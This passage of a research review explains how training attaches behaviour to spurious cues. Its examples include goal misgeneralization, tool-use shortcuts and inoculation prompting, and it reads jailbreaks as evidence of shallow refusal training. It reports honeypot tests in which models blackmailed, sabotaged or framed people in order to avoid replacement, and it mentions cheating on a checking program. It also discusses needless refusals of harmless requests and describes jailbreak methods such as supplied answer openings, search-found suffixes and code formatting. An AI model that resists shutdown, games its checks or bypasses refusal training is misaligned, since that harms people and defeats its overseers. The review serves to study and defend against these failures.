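Real training methods reach some solutions more easily than others, a tendency called inductive bias. The proof shows that training scores alone don't determine whether a model learns the cue or the target, not that it will learn the cue. An experiment of this kind therefore measures the bias of a particular model and training method, and another model might give the opposite result.

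Friedl and colleagues give an example that is harder to fix than capital letters. A human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to predict the labels. It might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or how the engineer would label it. These predictions differ only when the engineer makes a mistake, such as missing a subtle error. The researchers prove that if the engineer makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, every optimal model will predict the engineer's labels instead of whether the code is correct. Wrongly labelled examples do distinguish the two goals, but they reward the model for matching the engineer.

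### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of a model that keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for the wrong goal. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a neural network to play from the screen image, giving it 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

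In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the network still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The game generates its levels automatically, so the network had practised on many different layouts. From these it learned to handle obstacles but not to seek the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the network pursued it far more reliably, and raising that share helped further. This is early evidence against the simplest form of the variety hypothesis, because the network improved when the coin's position varied in a few levels, after varied layouts alone had failed to teach it to seek the coin.

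A count of collected coins would have hidden much of the failure, because a character running to the right often bumps into the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often a player that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the standard network got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline player. This small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava better.

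The cue is also easy to misdescribe. In training, running to the right and running to the wall were the same thing, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The character reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The training method also uses a second network, called a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. So the two networks had learned different cues, even though they were trained together on the same reward.

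Networks also don't favour the same features in every experiment. In another of the team's experiments, a network learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. By contrast, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained networks to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested each one on 276 pairs of objects. Of all the features, a diagonal cross attracted the networks most and the colour black least.

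Brown and Young did find that the networks' choices were orderly. For each network, they used some of the pairs to give every object a score. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the network would reach more often. The networks had never been trained to choose between two targets, so their training didn't require this consistency.

### Searching for the situations that separate the goals

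Moving the coin in 2% of levels is easy once someone suspects that the network is running to the right. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) wanted a training method that would find such levels without anyone having to identify the cue first.

Their main example is a mouse that should find the cheese in a maze, where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Ordinary training maximises the average reward. Suppose the cheese is worth one point and lies elsewhere in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average. Training never quite reaches the optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 points of it, it may produce this mouse. The researchers prove more generally that when levels where the two goals call for different behaviour are rarer than the margin by which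 training falls short, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as good enough.

Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward that the current policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the level and $V$ the expected reward. An adversary, which is a second part of the training program, picks the levels where regret is highest, and the mouse trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so it gets more and more of them. A policy whose worst regret is at most $\varepsilon$ must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it meets later. This approach is called minimax regret, since it minimises the maximum.

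The proof assumes that developers can train in the levels that separate the goals once the adversary has found them, and that the reward in those levels is correct. Both assumptions may fail for language models. If human graders are wrong about exactly the cases in which truth and plausibility differ, as in the example of the engineer, giving those cases more weight will teach the model the graders' mistakes more thoroughly.

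In practice nobody has a perfect adversary, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two existing methods. One saves high-regret levels found through ordinary sampling and replays them. The other also makes small random edits to those levels. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible reward in a level. The researchers used either the mouse's best score so far in that level or the exact answer from a program that solves the maze.

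The researchers tested the methods in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels that separated the goal from the cue from 0.001% to 10%. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%, whereas all the regret methods worked at 1%. When a dish marked the cheese's usual place, ordinary training needed only about 1%. The method with edits and exact answers succeeded in all three mazes at every share they tried above zero.

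In the third maze, the mouse had to collect keys and open chests, but was rewarded only for the chests. Training levels usually had far more chests than keys, so collecting every key was sensible, but test levels had far more keys than chests. The method with edits did worse than ordinary training when it relied on the mouse's own best scores. A mouse rarely scores well by chance where chests are scarce, so its best score was a poor estimate of the best possible score, and the adversary chose the wrong levels.

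### Unneeded web searches

The same design works with language models that use tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 500 factual questions, which a web search helps to answer, and 500 mathematical questions, which call for running Python code. They added a cue to every question of one kind and to none of the other kind. Then they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for 30 steps of reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. The model could search the web or run code at any point.

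If the cue accompanies only factual questions, "search when the question is factual" and "search when the cue is there" give the same result throughout training. The researchers used six cues in separate runs. Three suggested searching, such as a label imitating an entry in a web index, and three suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook. To test the model, they asked it each question with and without the cue, then subtracted its rate of tool use without the cue from its rate with the cue. The interesting questions were those the tool couldn't help with.

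The largest effect came from the web-index label. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that the model had not trained on:

| Model | Correct, with / without label (%) | Searches, with / without label (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.6 / 90.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Trained without the cue | 86.8 / 89.2 | 1.5 / 0.1 | +1.4 |
| Trained with the cue | 83.0 / 84.4 | 40.1 / 0.9 | +39.2 |
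| Trained with the cue and a reward for necessary tool use | 92.8 / 88.8 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.0 |

The model trained with the cue searched the web on 0.9% of plain problems and on 40.1% of the same problems with the label, a difference of 39.2 points. The label alone explains very little of this, because the difference was only 1.4 points for the model trained without the cue. The other 37.8 points come from pairing the label with factual questions in training. The needless searches are hard to detect from accuracy, which the label lowered by only 1.4 points, because the model could ignore what it found and still solve the problem.

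The programming cues had no comparable effect. Yang and colleagues attached them to the mathematical questions in the same way, but the model ran barely more code on factual questions than the comparison models did. They attribute this to the model having learned to search well but not to use code well. Over the 30 steps, its accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics.

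The cues might also have differed in how well they suited the tools, so the researchers swapped them. Search cues attached to mathematical questions still produced no shortcut, as one would expect if the model had learned no useful habit for a cue to trigger. Programming cues attached to factual questions raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 points. So the shortcut appeared only for the tool the model had learned to use, and it was much stronger when the cue's meaning fitted that tool. The evidence about skill is weak, because the researchers tested only one well-learned tool and one badly learned one, and ran each condition once.

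They also weakened the link between cue and tool. When the cue was an instruction about answer format, its effect on difficult mathematics problems was 21.7 points if it always went with search, 11.7 if it did so 80% of the time, and zero at 70%. The cue therefore still had an effect when a fifth of its examples went against it, whereas in CoinRun, separating the cue from the coin in only 2% of levels made a large difference. The rewards may explain much of this contrast, because an example that separates cue from target teaches little if both responses earn the same reward. A CoinRun player that ran past the coin lost all its points, while a model that searched unnecessarily lost nothing if its answer was right.

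Yang and colleagues tried a remedy that fits this account. They had another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and they deducted half a point for each unnecessary call. Unneeded searches fell to almost nothing for all three search cues, and accuracy on the mathematics held up. A model that had only learned to search less would also make no unneeded searches here, so a complete test has to check that the model still searches when a factual question requires it.

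### Tying a trait to an instruction on purpose

Developers can also use a model's tendency to attach behaviour to cues. When training data teach something useful along with something unwanted, developers can add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. If the model ties the trait to the instruction, the trait should disappear with it. Two teams independently proposed this method, which is called inoculation prompting.

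In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model answered in English and still often used capitals. An instruction to use capitals had the reverse effect. The separation was imperfect, because the Spanish instruction also weakened the habit of using capitals.

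*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to an ambiguous training set. Users always proposed correct solutions to arithmetic problems, and the model praised the users and confirmed the solutions. These examples fitted both "confirm correct solutions" and "confirm whatever the user says". After ordinary fine-tuning, the model often confirmed wrong solutions too. It did so less often if the training prompts had told it to behave as if the solution was correct. The instruction was much less effective with "respond" in place of "behave".

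Both teams found that unrelated instructions worked badly, so just changing the prompt between training and use is not enough. Wichers and colleagues also found that an instruction generally worked better the more strongly it produced the unwanted behaviour before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five cases. In the fifth, no instruction produced the behaviour, probably because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions. Tan and colleagues suggest that a fitting instruction makes the examples less surprising because the model already does what they show, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

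A model's behavior can appear to depend almost entirely on a cue. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated on a number puzzle almost every time when the prompt mentioned a loophole in the checking program, and almost never after the researchers removed that sentence.

But in later tests, inoculated traits returned under other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the fine-tuned models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler when they had no instruction, but they nearly always did when given the original one. Some also did so when told to be funny in role-play, or even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly reports that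 after researchers tied an invented word to bad behaviour, a prompt that negated the instruction containing the word often still produced the behaviour.

An instruction's meaning affects whether the model links the trait to it, but later its wording can trigger the trait even when the meaning is reversed. Training on the model's own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduces this problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. The original instruction later caused misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if the training answers were the model's own, and 21.6% if another model had written them. With the model's own answers, instructions with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer had any effect.

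### Choosing the cue and checking the result

A designer has to decide how reliable the cue should be. A cue that always accompanies the target gives the clearest test of which one the model prefers when the training data fit both. Real training data usually contain exceptions, so a forecast about them is better based on several versions of the test, each with a different share of examples that separate the cue from the target. The designer should state what that share is measured against. Yang and colleagues counted exceptions among the examples with the cue, while Langosco and colleagues counted them among all levels, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The designer also has to check that the reward in the examples that separate the two favours the target.

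The cue's meaning also needs thought. A label that suggests searching is a realistic cue for search, but the model may have linked the two before the experiment. An arbitrary cue avoids that problem but may have no effect, which would be weak evidence about more natural cues, such as the alarming wording that often accompanies requests a model should refuse. Researchers can measure how much the meaning contributes by using both kinds of cue and swapping them, as Yang and colleagues did.

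If the cue is a system prompt, its distance from the model's usual character also matters. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* measured how closely a trained habit stayed tied to its training prompt by taking the habit's rate under that prompt and subtracting its average rate under other prompts. Across 120 fine-tuned models, this difference tended to be larger when the training prompt put the model in a state further from its default, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other. A habit trained under a bland prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" may appear so often under other prompts that a test for attachment to the training prompt finds nothing.

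The most common way to misread a test is to mistake a lost skill for a changed goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) takes its clearest illustration from an existing network that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned the network's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. It could no longer navigate well, so the test couldn't show what its goal was. When they instead replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the network moved skilfully past the obstacles and kept following the guide, even though it was losing points and its input included those losses.

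Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the model can still do the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally test this by checking whether a little extra training or a better prompt restores good performance quickly compared with learning the task from scratch. For the model that forwards complaints, the experimenter could ask it, in ordinary type, whether a smoking battery is dangerous.

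A test can also miss a cue the model learned if none of its prompts contain that cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

Finally, a single training run is weak evidence. In the experiment with the Hitler persona, the researchers trained the models on the same data with the same settings and changed only the random seed. The instruction to be funny in role-play had no effect on some of the models but led others to give Hitler's name up to 90% of the time.

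## Reading jailbreaks as tests of what refusal training attached to

Developers train language models to refuse requests when an answer would help someone do serious harm. They fine-tune the models on example refusals and, in reinforcement learning, reward them for refusing harmful requests. They want refusal to depend on the harm an answer could do. But harmful requests in training data also tend to share a vocabulary and a format, and the refusals mostly begin with the same few words. Refusal could come to depend on any of these surface cues instead.

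A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks change only a surface feature of the request and leave its harm the same. They can serve as natural experiments, much as customs in Taiwan and on the kibbutzim did by separating childhood closeness from kinship. If refusal depended only on harm, changing the surface feature would not get the model to answer.

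### The first few tokens

One cue that researchers have studied in particular detail is in the model's answer rather than in the request. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on all the text so far. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) examined Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models that each come in a base version and an aligned version, which has had safety training. Given 330 harmful requests, the aligned Llama began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

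These openings have a large effect even without safety training. The base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its answer with "I cannot" lowered the rate to 16.4%, and a slightly longer apology lowered it to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin.

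To see whether this happens, Qi and colleagues gave the base and aligned models the same harmful requests together with the same harmful answers, and compared the models' predictions at each position in the answer. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

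Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and $v$ runs over all possible next tokens.

In an invented example, there are only two possible tokens, one that refuses and one that complies. At the first position, the base model gives the refusing token a probability of 10% and the aligned model gives it 98%. The divergence is $0.98\ln(0.98/0.10)+0.02\ln(0.02/0.90)\approx 2.16$. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the base model still gives the refusing token 10%, and the aligned model gives it 12%. The divergence there is only $0.12\ln(0.12/0.10)+0.88\ln(0.88/0.90)\approx 0.002$, because training barely changed the probabilities at that position.

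The real models showed the same pattern, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports it in the newer Llama-3.1-8B too, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within twenty tokens.

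Divergence shows that two models differ, not that one is safer. Earlier researchers had also seen the fading in fine-tuning unrelated to safety, so it is not specific to refusal. The behavioural evidence is stronger. Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the aligned Llama continue. The model almost never gave a harmful answer when it wrote its own opening, but did so for 42.1% of requests after five supplied tokens and 57.0% after forty.

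A model can have this weakness and still do very well in ordinary tests. If $h$ is a harmful answer and $h_1$ is its first token, then

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

If training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.0009. An ordinary test can't show whether training has affected anything beyond the first token.

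Shallow alignment explains several weaknesses that researchers had found separately. Some jailbreaks supply the opening of the model's response. Others add a string of characters to the request, usually chosen by an automated search only to make an agreeable opening more likely. Changing how randomly the model picks tokens can also work, because a few of many attempts will happen not to start with a refusal. Shallow alignment is also consistent with how quickly later fine-tuning can erode refusal, since that training changes the opening tokens most. Qi and colleagues don't claim that shallow alignment explains every jailbreak.

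### Why training stops there

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to cases missing from training. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would come after one. The training examples therefore don't distinguish "open with a refusal" from "don't give harmful help at any point", because the same answers satisfy both rules.

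Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the later tokens of a refusal contribute little to training, because a token the model already predicts well changes the weights only slightly. In two base Llama models, the probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few tokens of a refusal and then levelled off. Lyu and colleagues prove that the later tokens contribute almost nothing as this probability approaches 1. The measured probabilities were nearer 0.5, so the proof describes an idealised case.

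Bach and colleagues blame the way models process text in sequence. In their account, early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive a strong training signal, which weakens later in the answer. They also counted the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did. After a harmful request and a harmful opening, they found about 45 at the early positions and 35 after the fifteenth, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless requests. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, so safety training had changed the model's general style as well as how it handled harmful content.

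These explanations differ on how hard the problem should be to fix. If the signal faded with position, it would be hard to change anything deep in an answer with ordinary fine-tuning, but if the right examples were missing, adding them should be enough.

### Repairing the opening and what follows it

Qi and colleagues added the missing examples, in which a harmful request is followed by the beginning of a harmful answer and then, abruptly, a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests. Half the time the model saw an ordinary refusal, and half the time the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text. To keep the model useful, they mixed in four harmless requests for every harmful one, with the original model's own answers. The examples with delayed refusals are disambiguating, because a model that has learned only to open with a refusal gets them wrong.

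The table gives the share of the 330 harmful requests for which each kind of jailbreak succeeded against the aligned Llama.

| What changed | Before (%) | After recovery training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| String added to the request by automated search | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

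Ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred examples changed behaviour deep in the answer, which suggests that missing examples matter more than position in the answer. Training on one kind of bad start also helped against jailbreaks that never supply an opening, although attack strings found by search still worked half as often as before. Scores on tests of general ability stayed about the same, but the model's win rate against an older model in a comparison of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

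Bach and colleagues tried a different fix, penalising the tokens that the base model still favoured in harmful answers. Jailbreaks that supplied an opening then succeeded 0.5% of the time on Llama-2-7B, down from 23.0%, and 16.4% of the time on the newer Qwen-3-8B, down from 96.1%. On Qwen-2.5-7B the rate only fell from 85.9% to 44.3%, so a method that stops nearly all of these jailbreaks on one model may still let many through on another.

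The second repair from Qi and colleagues protects the opening tokens during later fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every token in the new examples. Their version multiplies the push at position $t$ by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta_t\Delta_t}},\qquad \Delta_t=\ln\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\beta_t$ sets how tightly to hold position $t$. At the start the two models agree, so $\Delta_t=0$ and the weight is 1. Suppose a token has become twenty times as likely as it was in the aligned model. With $\beta_t=2$, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight drops to about 0.005 and learning there almost stops. With $\beta_t=0.1$, which they used after the fifth, it is still about 0.85.

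After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers to 88.9% of the test requests. With the protected opening, the figure was 4.6%. The model could still learn harmless tasks, though sometimes less well. On a set of math word problems, it reached 37.4% accuracy, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method works this well without making refusal any deeper, which is further evidence of how much refusal depends on a handful of tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, a 2026 follow-up, selects the tokens to protect by identity instead of position, choosing the 50 whose probabilities differ most between the aligned and base models.

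Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that more varied examples don't address the underlying problem. In their view, ordinary training teaches a model to judge safety only implicitly, and what the model learns about tone and style obscures that lesson. They add a special token used only to classify the text as benign or malicious. The model repeats the classification as it writes, and if the result changes to malicious and stays that way for a few steps, the system inserts the start of a refusal.

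When the researchers supplied 40 tokens of a harmful answer, Li and Kim's version of Llama-2-7B continued harmfully 2.1% of the time, compared with 4.5% for recovery training. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams started from different versions of Llama and used different training data. Attacks that used unusual sampling settings no longer worked at all. Checking often at first and then less often kept the extra computation below 20%. Li and Kim's success is also of a different kind, because although their classifier shows that a model can learn to detect harm throughout an answer, a rule added from outside turns that detection into a refusal.

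### Changing the request

Refusal often weakens when a request keeps its aim but changes in style, framing or grammatical tense. A model may also refuse a request in one language and answer it in another. Refusal can also weaken when the request is in an unusual format, such as computer code or encoded text.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, identify mismatched generalization as one cause of this. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to answer in a form where nobody trained it to refuse.

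These cases are weaker experiments than they look, for two reasons. People who search for jailbreaks keep the ones that work, so a high success rate shows a model's worst case rather than how strongly refusal usually depends on a cue. A better method is to fix the list of changes in advance, as the refusal test SORRY-Bench does with 19 changes, which *PsychoSafe* (2026) groups into style, persuasion, ciphers and translation. The change may also alter more than the wording. A persuasive request supplies a reason to comply, and a question in the past tense may really be about history. Researchers therefore have to check that the answer still provides the same harmful help.

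*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense, a kind missing from its earlier refusal training. The fine-tuning data included 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and the model was tested on 50 other requests. It learned to refuse past-tense requests, but it also refused more harmless requests as the share of refusals in the training mix grew. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, the model refused 6% of harmless requests, and harmful past-tense requests succeeded 24% of the time.

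Refusal training also helps with some other kinds of change but not others. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a public set of harmful requests with refusals, mixed with harmless conversations. They compared this with their own method, which trains the model's internal signs of harm and of refusal to appear together.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Original (%) | Refusal fine-tuning (%) | Linking harm to refusal (%) |
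|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks by rewording | 47.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 65.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Jailbreaks by nested scenarios | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Jailbreaks by code format | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 |

Refusal fine-tuning greatly reduced three kinds of jailbreak but did nothing to stop the fourth. It also more than doubled needless refusals. The same thing happened with Qwen-2.5-7B. So fine-tuning can work against several kinds of wording, but it may still fail against another.

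Needless refusals are also evidence about cues, because they often occur when a request contains the cue without the harm, the reverse of a jailbreak. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each request in a model's own training set. For example, a request for help faking customer testimonials also mentions making a video, which is harmless. The model refused 3.6% of the stripped requests before safety training and 71.4% afterwards, even though the training had included harmless examples. When the researchers rewrote the stripped requests to resemble the originals less, the rate fell to 45.4%.

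Other work suggests how this happens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that training on harmful requests affects a model's responses to harmless requests that look harmful in much the same way as it affects its responses to harmful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes part of the problem to stock refusal phrases in the training answers, which make models more sensitive to superficial cues than explanations of the refusal do.

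The recovery training that deepened refusal can also make a model refuse many more harmless requests. Xue and colleagues applied a similar method to Llama-2, adding about 22,000 ordinary harmless requests to keep it useful. On a set of harmless requests that even strong models tend to refuse, refusals still rose from 4.9% to 99.9%. The model also refused 51.2% of a set of mathematical word problems. The model that Qi and colleagues trained probably didn't refuse so many, since its accuracy on the same kind of problem barely changed, so the effect must depend heavily on details of the training. But O'Regan (2025) reports in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that Peter Henderson, one of the leaders of that study, also called deeper safety training "a careful balancing act".

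Harmless training examples that share the cues make the balance much easier to strike. When Xue and colleagues replaced the 22,000 ordinary requests with 248 based on the stripped ones, the refusal rate was 1.0% on the word problems and 55.3% on the difficult harmless requests. The second rate is still poor, but it was 99.9% with the ordinary requests. Supplied openings succeeded slightly more often, on 5.8% of harmful requests instead of 3.3%. A few disambiguating examples did more than many unrelated ones, as in the grammar experiments with RoBERTa.

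Research from late 2026 still finds that cues strongly affect refusals. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmless requests that eight models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that has no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), mentioning a supreme court raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless requests about violence from 15% to 40% in French and from 13% to 54% in German. The effect was much smaller in Gemma 4 E4B, a newer small model.

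Shallow alignment may be less of a problem in models that reason before they answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) calls current safety training shallow, but describes a way to train a model to assess a conversation before replying. Most of the change from training then appears in the assessment, around the point where the model decides. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that after its own reasoning-based training, divergence stays high throughout answers to safety-related requests and low on general ones. These results come from open models. Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on the leading closed models because it requires token probabilities from both the base and finished models.

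### Three readings of a jailbreak

When a surface change defeats refusal, refusal may have been attached to the surface, but there are two other possible explanations. The model may also have been trying to be helpful or to follow instructions, and this outweighed its disposition to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives. Or the model may not have understood what the request was for, in which case even a disposition firmly attached to harm would not have been triggered.

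The basic way to check that a model understands an altered request is to show it the request in a separate conversation and ask what the request is for and whether answering could cause harm. Wei and colleagues label off-topic answers "unclear" and count them as neither refusal nor compliance.

The experimenter has to vary the cue and the conflict separately to distinguish a missing cue from a conflict. One version of the request changes the surface without adding pressure to comply, and another keeps the familiar surface but adds an instruction that conflicts with refusing.

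| Reading | Recognises the harm when asked | Changed surface only | Conflicting instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal depends on the surface | Yes | Complies | Refuses |
| Helpfulness outweighs refusal | Yes | Refuses | Complies |
| The model doesn't understand the altered request | No | Complies or gives an unclear answer | Refuses |

A conflicting instruction also makes the prompt longer and stranger, which could itself explain why a jailbreak works. To control for this, Wei and colleagues kept the form of one such instruction but reversed its meaning. GPT-4 then gave no forbidden answers on their test set, which suggests that the conflict, rather than the prompt's unusual appearance, made the jailbreak work.

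A model may recognise harm when asked about it but fail to consider it while answering. Researchers can look for this in open models by averaging a model's internal activity over many harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. They treat the difference as a direction that represents harm. They find a direction for refusal in a similar way, at a slightly later point in the prompt.

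*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports a test of whether the two directions differ in meaning. The researchers gave a model harmless requests and asked it whether each one could cause harm. Pushing the model's activity along the harm direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No". The second result is weaker evidence, because "No" is also a natural start to a refusal. Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely in place. This resembles the case of people who knew that a sibling was adopted but still felt the usual aversion, since in both cases the response did not follow the available information.

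Chua and colleagues found that jailbreaks differ in this respect. In Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to play a character suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong, which fits either of the first two readings. Rewording suppressed the harm signal, which looks more like a failure to recognise harm. The model complied in those cases even though the refusal signal was present, so that signal isn't enough to make the model refuse. With code format, both signals were weak and recovered only moderately while the model wrote its answer. This may be why code jailbreaks were the hardest to repair, since linking refusal to harm detection does little if the model doesn't detect the harm.

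Supplied openings are a harder case. The model probably understands the request, because it refuses the same request when it writes its own opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models retain a clear internal signal of harm deep into a harmful answer. When Bach and colleagues supplied openings to the original Qwen-3-8B, it gave 369 harmful answers to 384 requests, and 136 of those answers explicitly discussed safety.

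But the remaining two readings both fit. Qi and colleagues treat the failure as a sign that training attached refusal to the opening tokens. Wei and colleagues would call it a conflict, because pretraining strongly favours continuing an answer in the way it began. An experimenter could distinguish between them by supplying bad openings unrelated to harm, such as the first lines of a mistaken calculation. If the model continues the mistake as readily as it continues harmful text, the cause is probably a general tendency to continue what it has started. If it corrects the calculation but not the harmful answer, the weakness is specific to refusal.

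## Varying the training contexts and testing in new ones

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how language models behave as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as an email account instead of only talking to a user. In the best-known scenario, which Willison outlines in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that a newer system will soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

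When Anthropic tested 16 models, leading models took harmful actions to reach their goals or to keep running if the pressure was strong enough, as TechTalks reported in *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025). Anthropic named this kind of behaviour agentic misalignment. A honeypot evaluation is a staged scenario that gives a model the chance to reach its goal by misconduct.

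In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues later looked for the cause in Claude's training. They used three honeypots in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. In a sample of the reasoning behind such choices, a model called blackmail an "ethical gray area" and went ahead because its goal was to serve American interests and it could not do that once shut down.

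Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this was enough while people used the models mostly for chatting, but not once the models became agents. They also think that when a model faces a situation its safety training did not cover, it falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AI.

They considered two other explanations. Safety training might have rewarded the misconduct by accident, or training in skills such as coding might have taught bad habits that spread. They rejected both, partly because misconduct fell during reinforcement learning even in a comparison model that had received no special preparation. But that run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about the effects of skills training.

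### Does the name "Claude" act as a cue?

In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another, randomly chosen name. It still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude.

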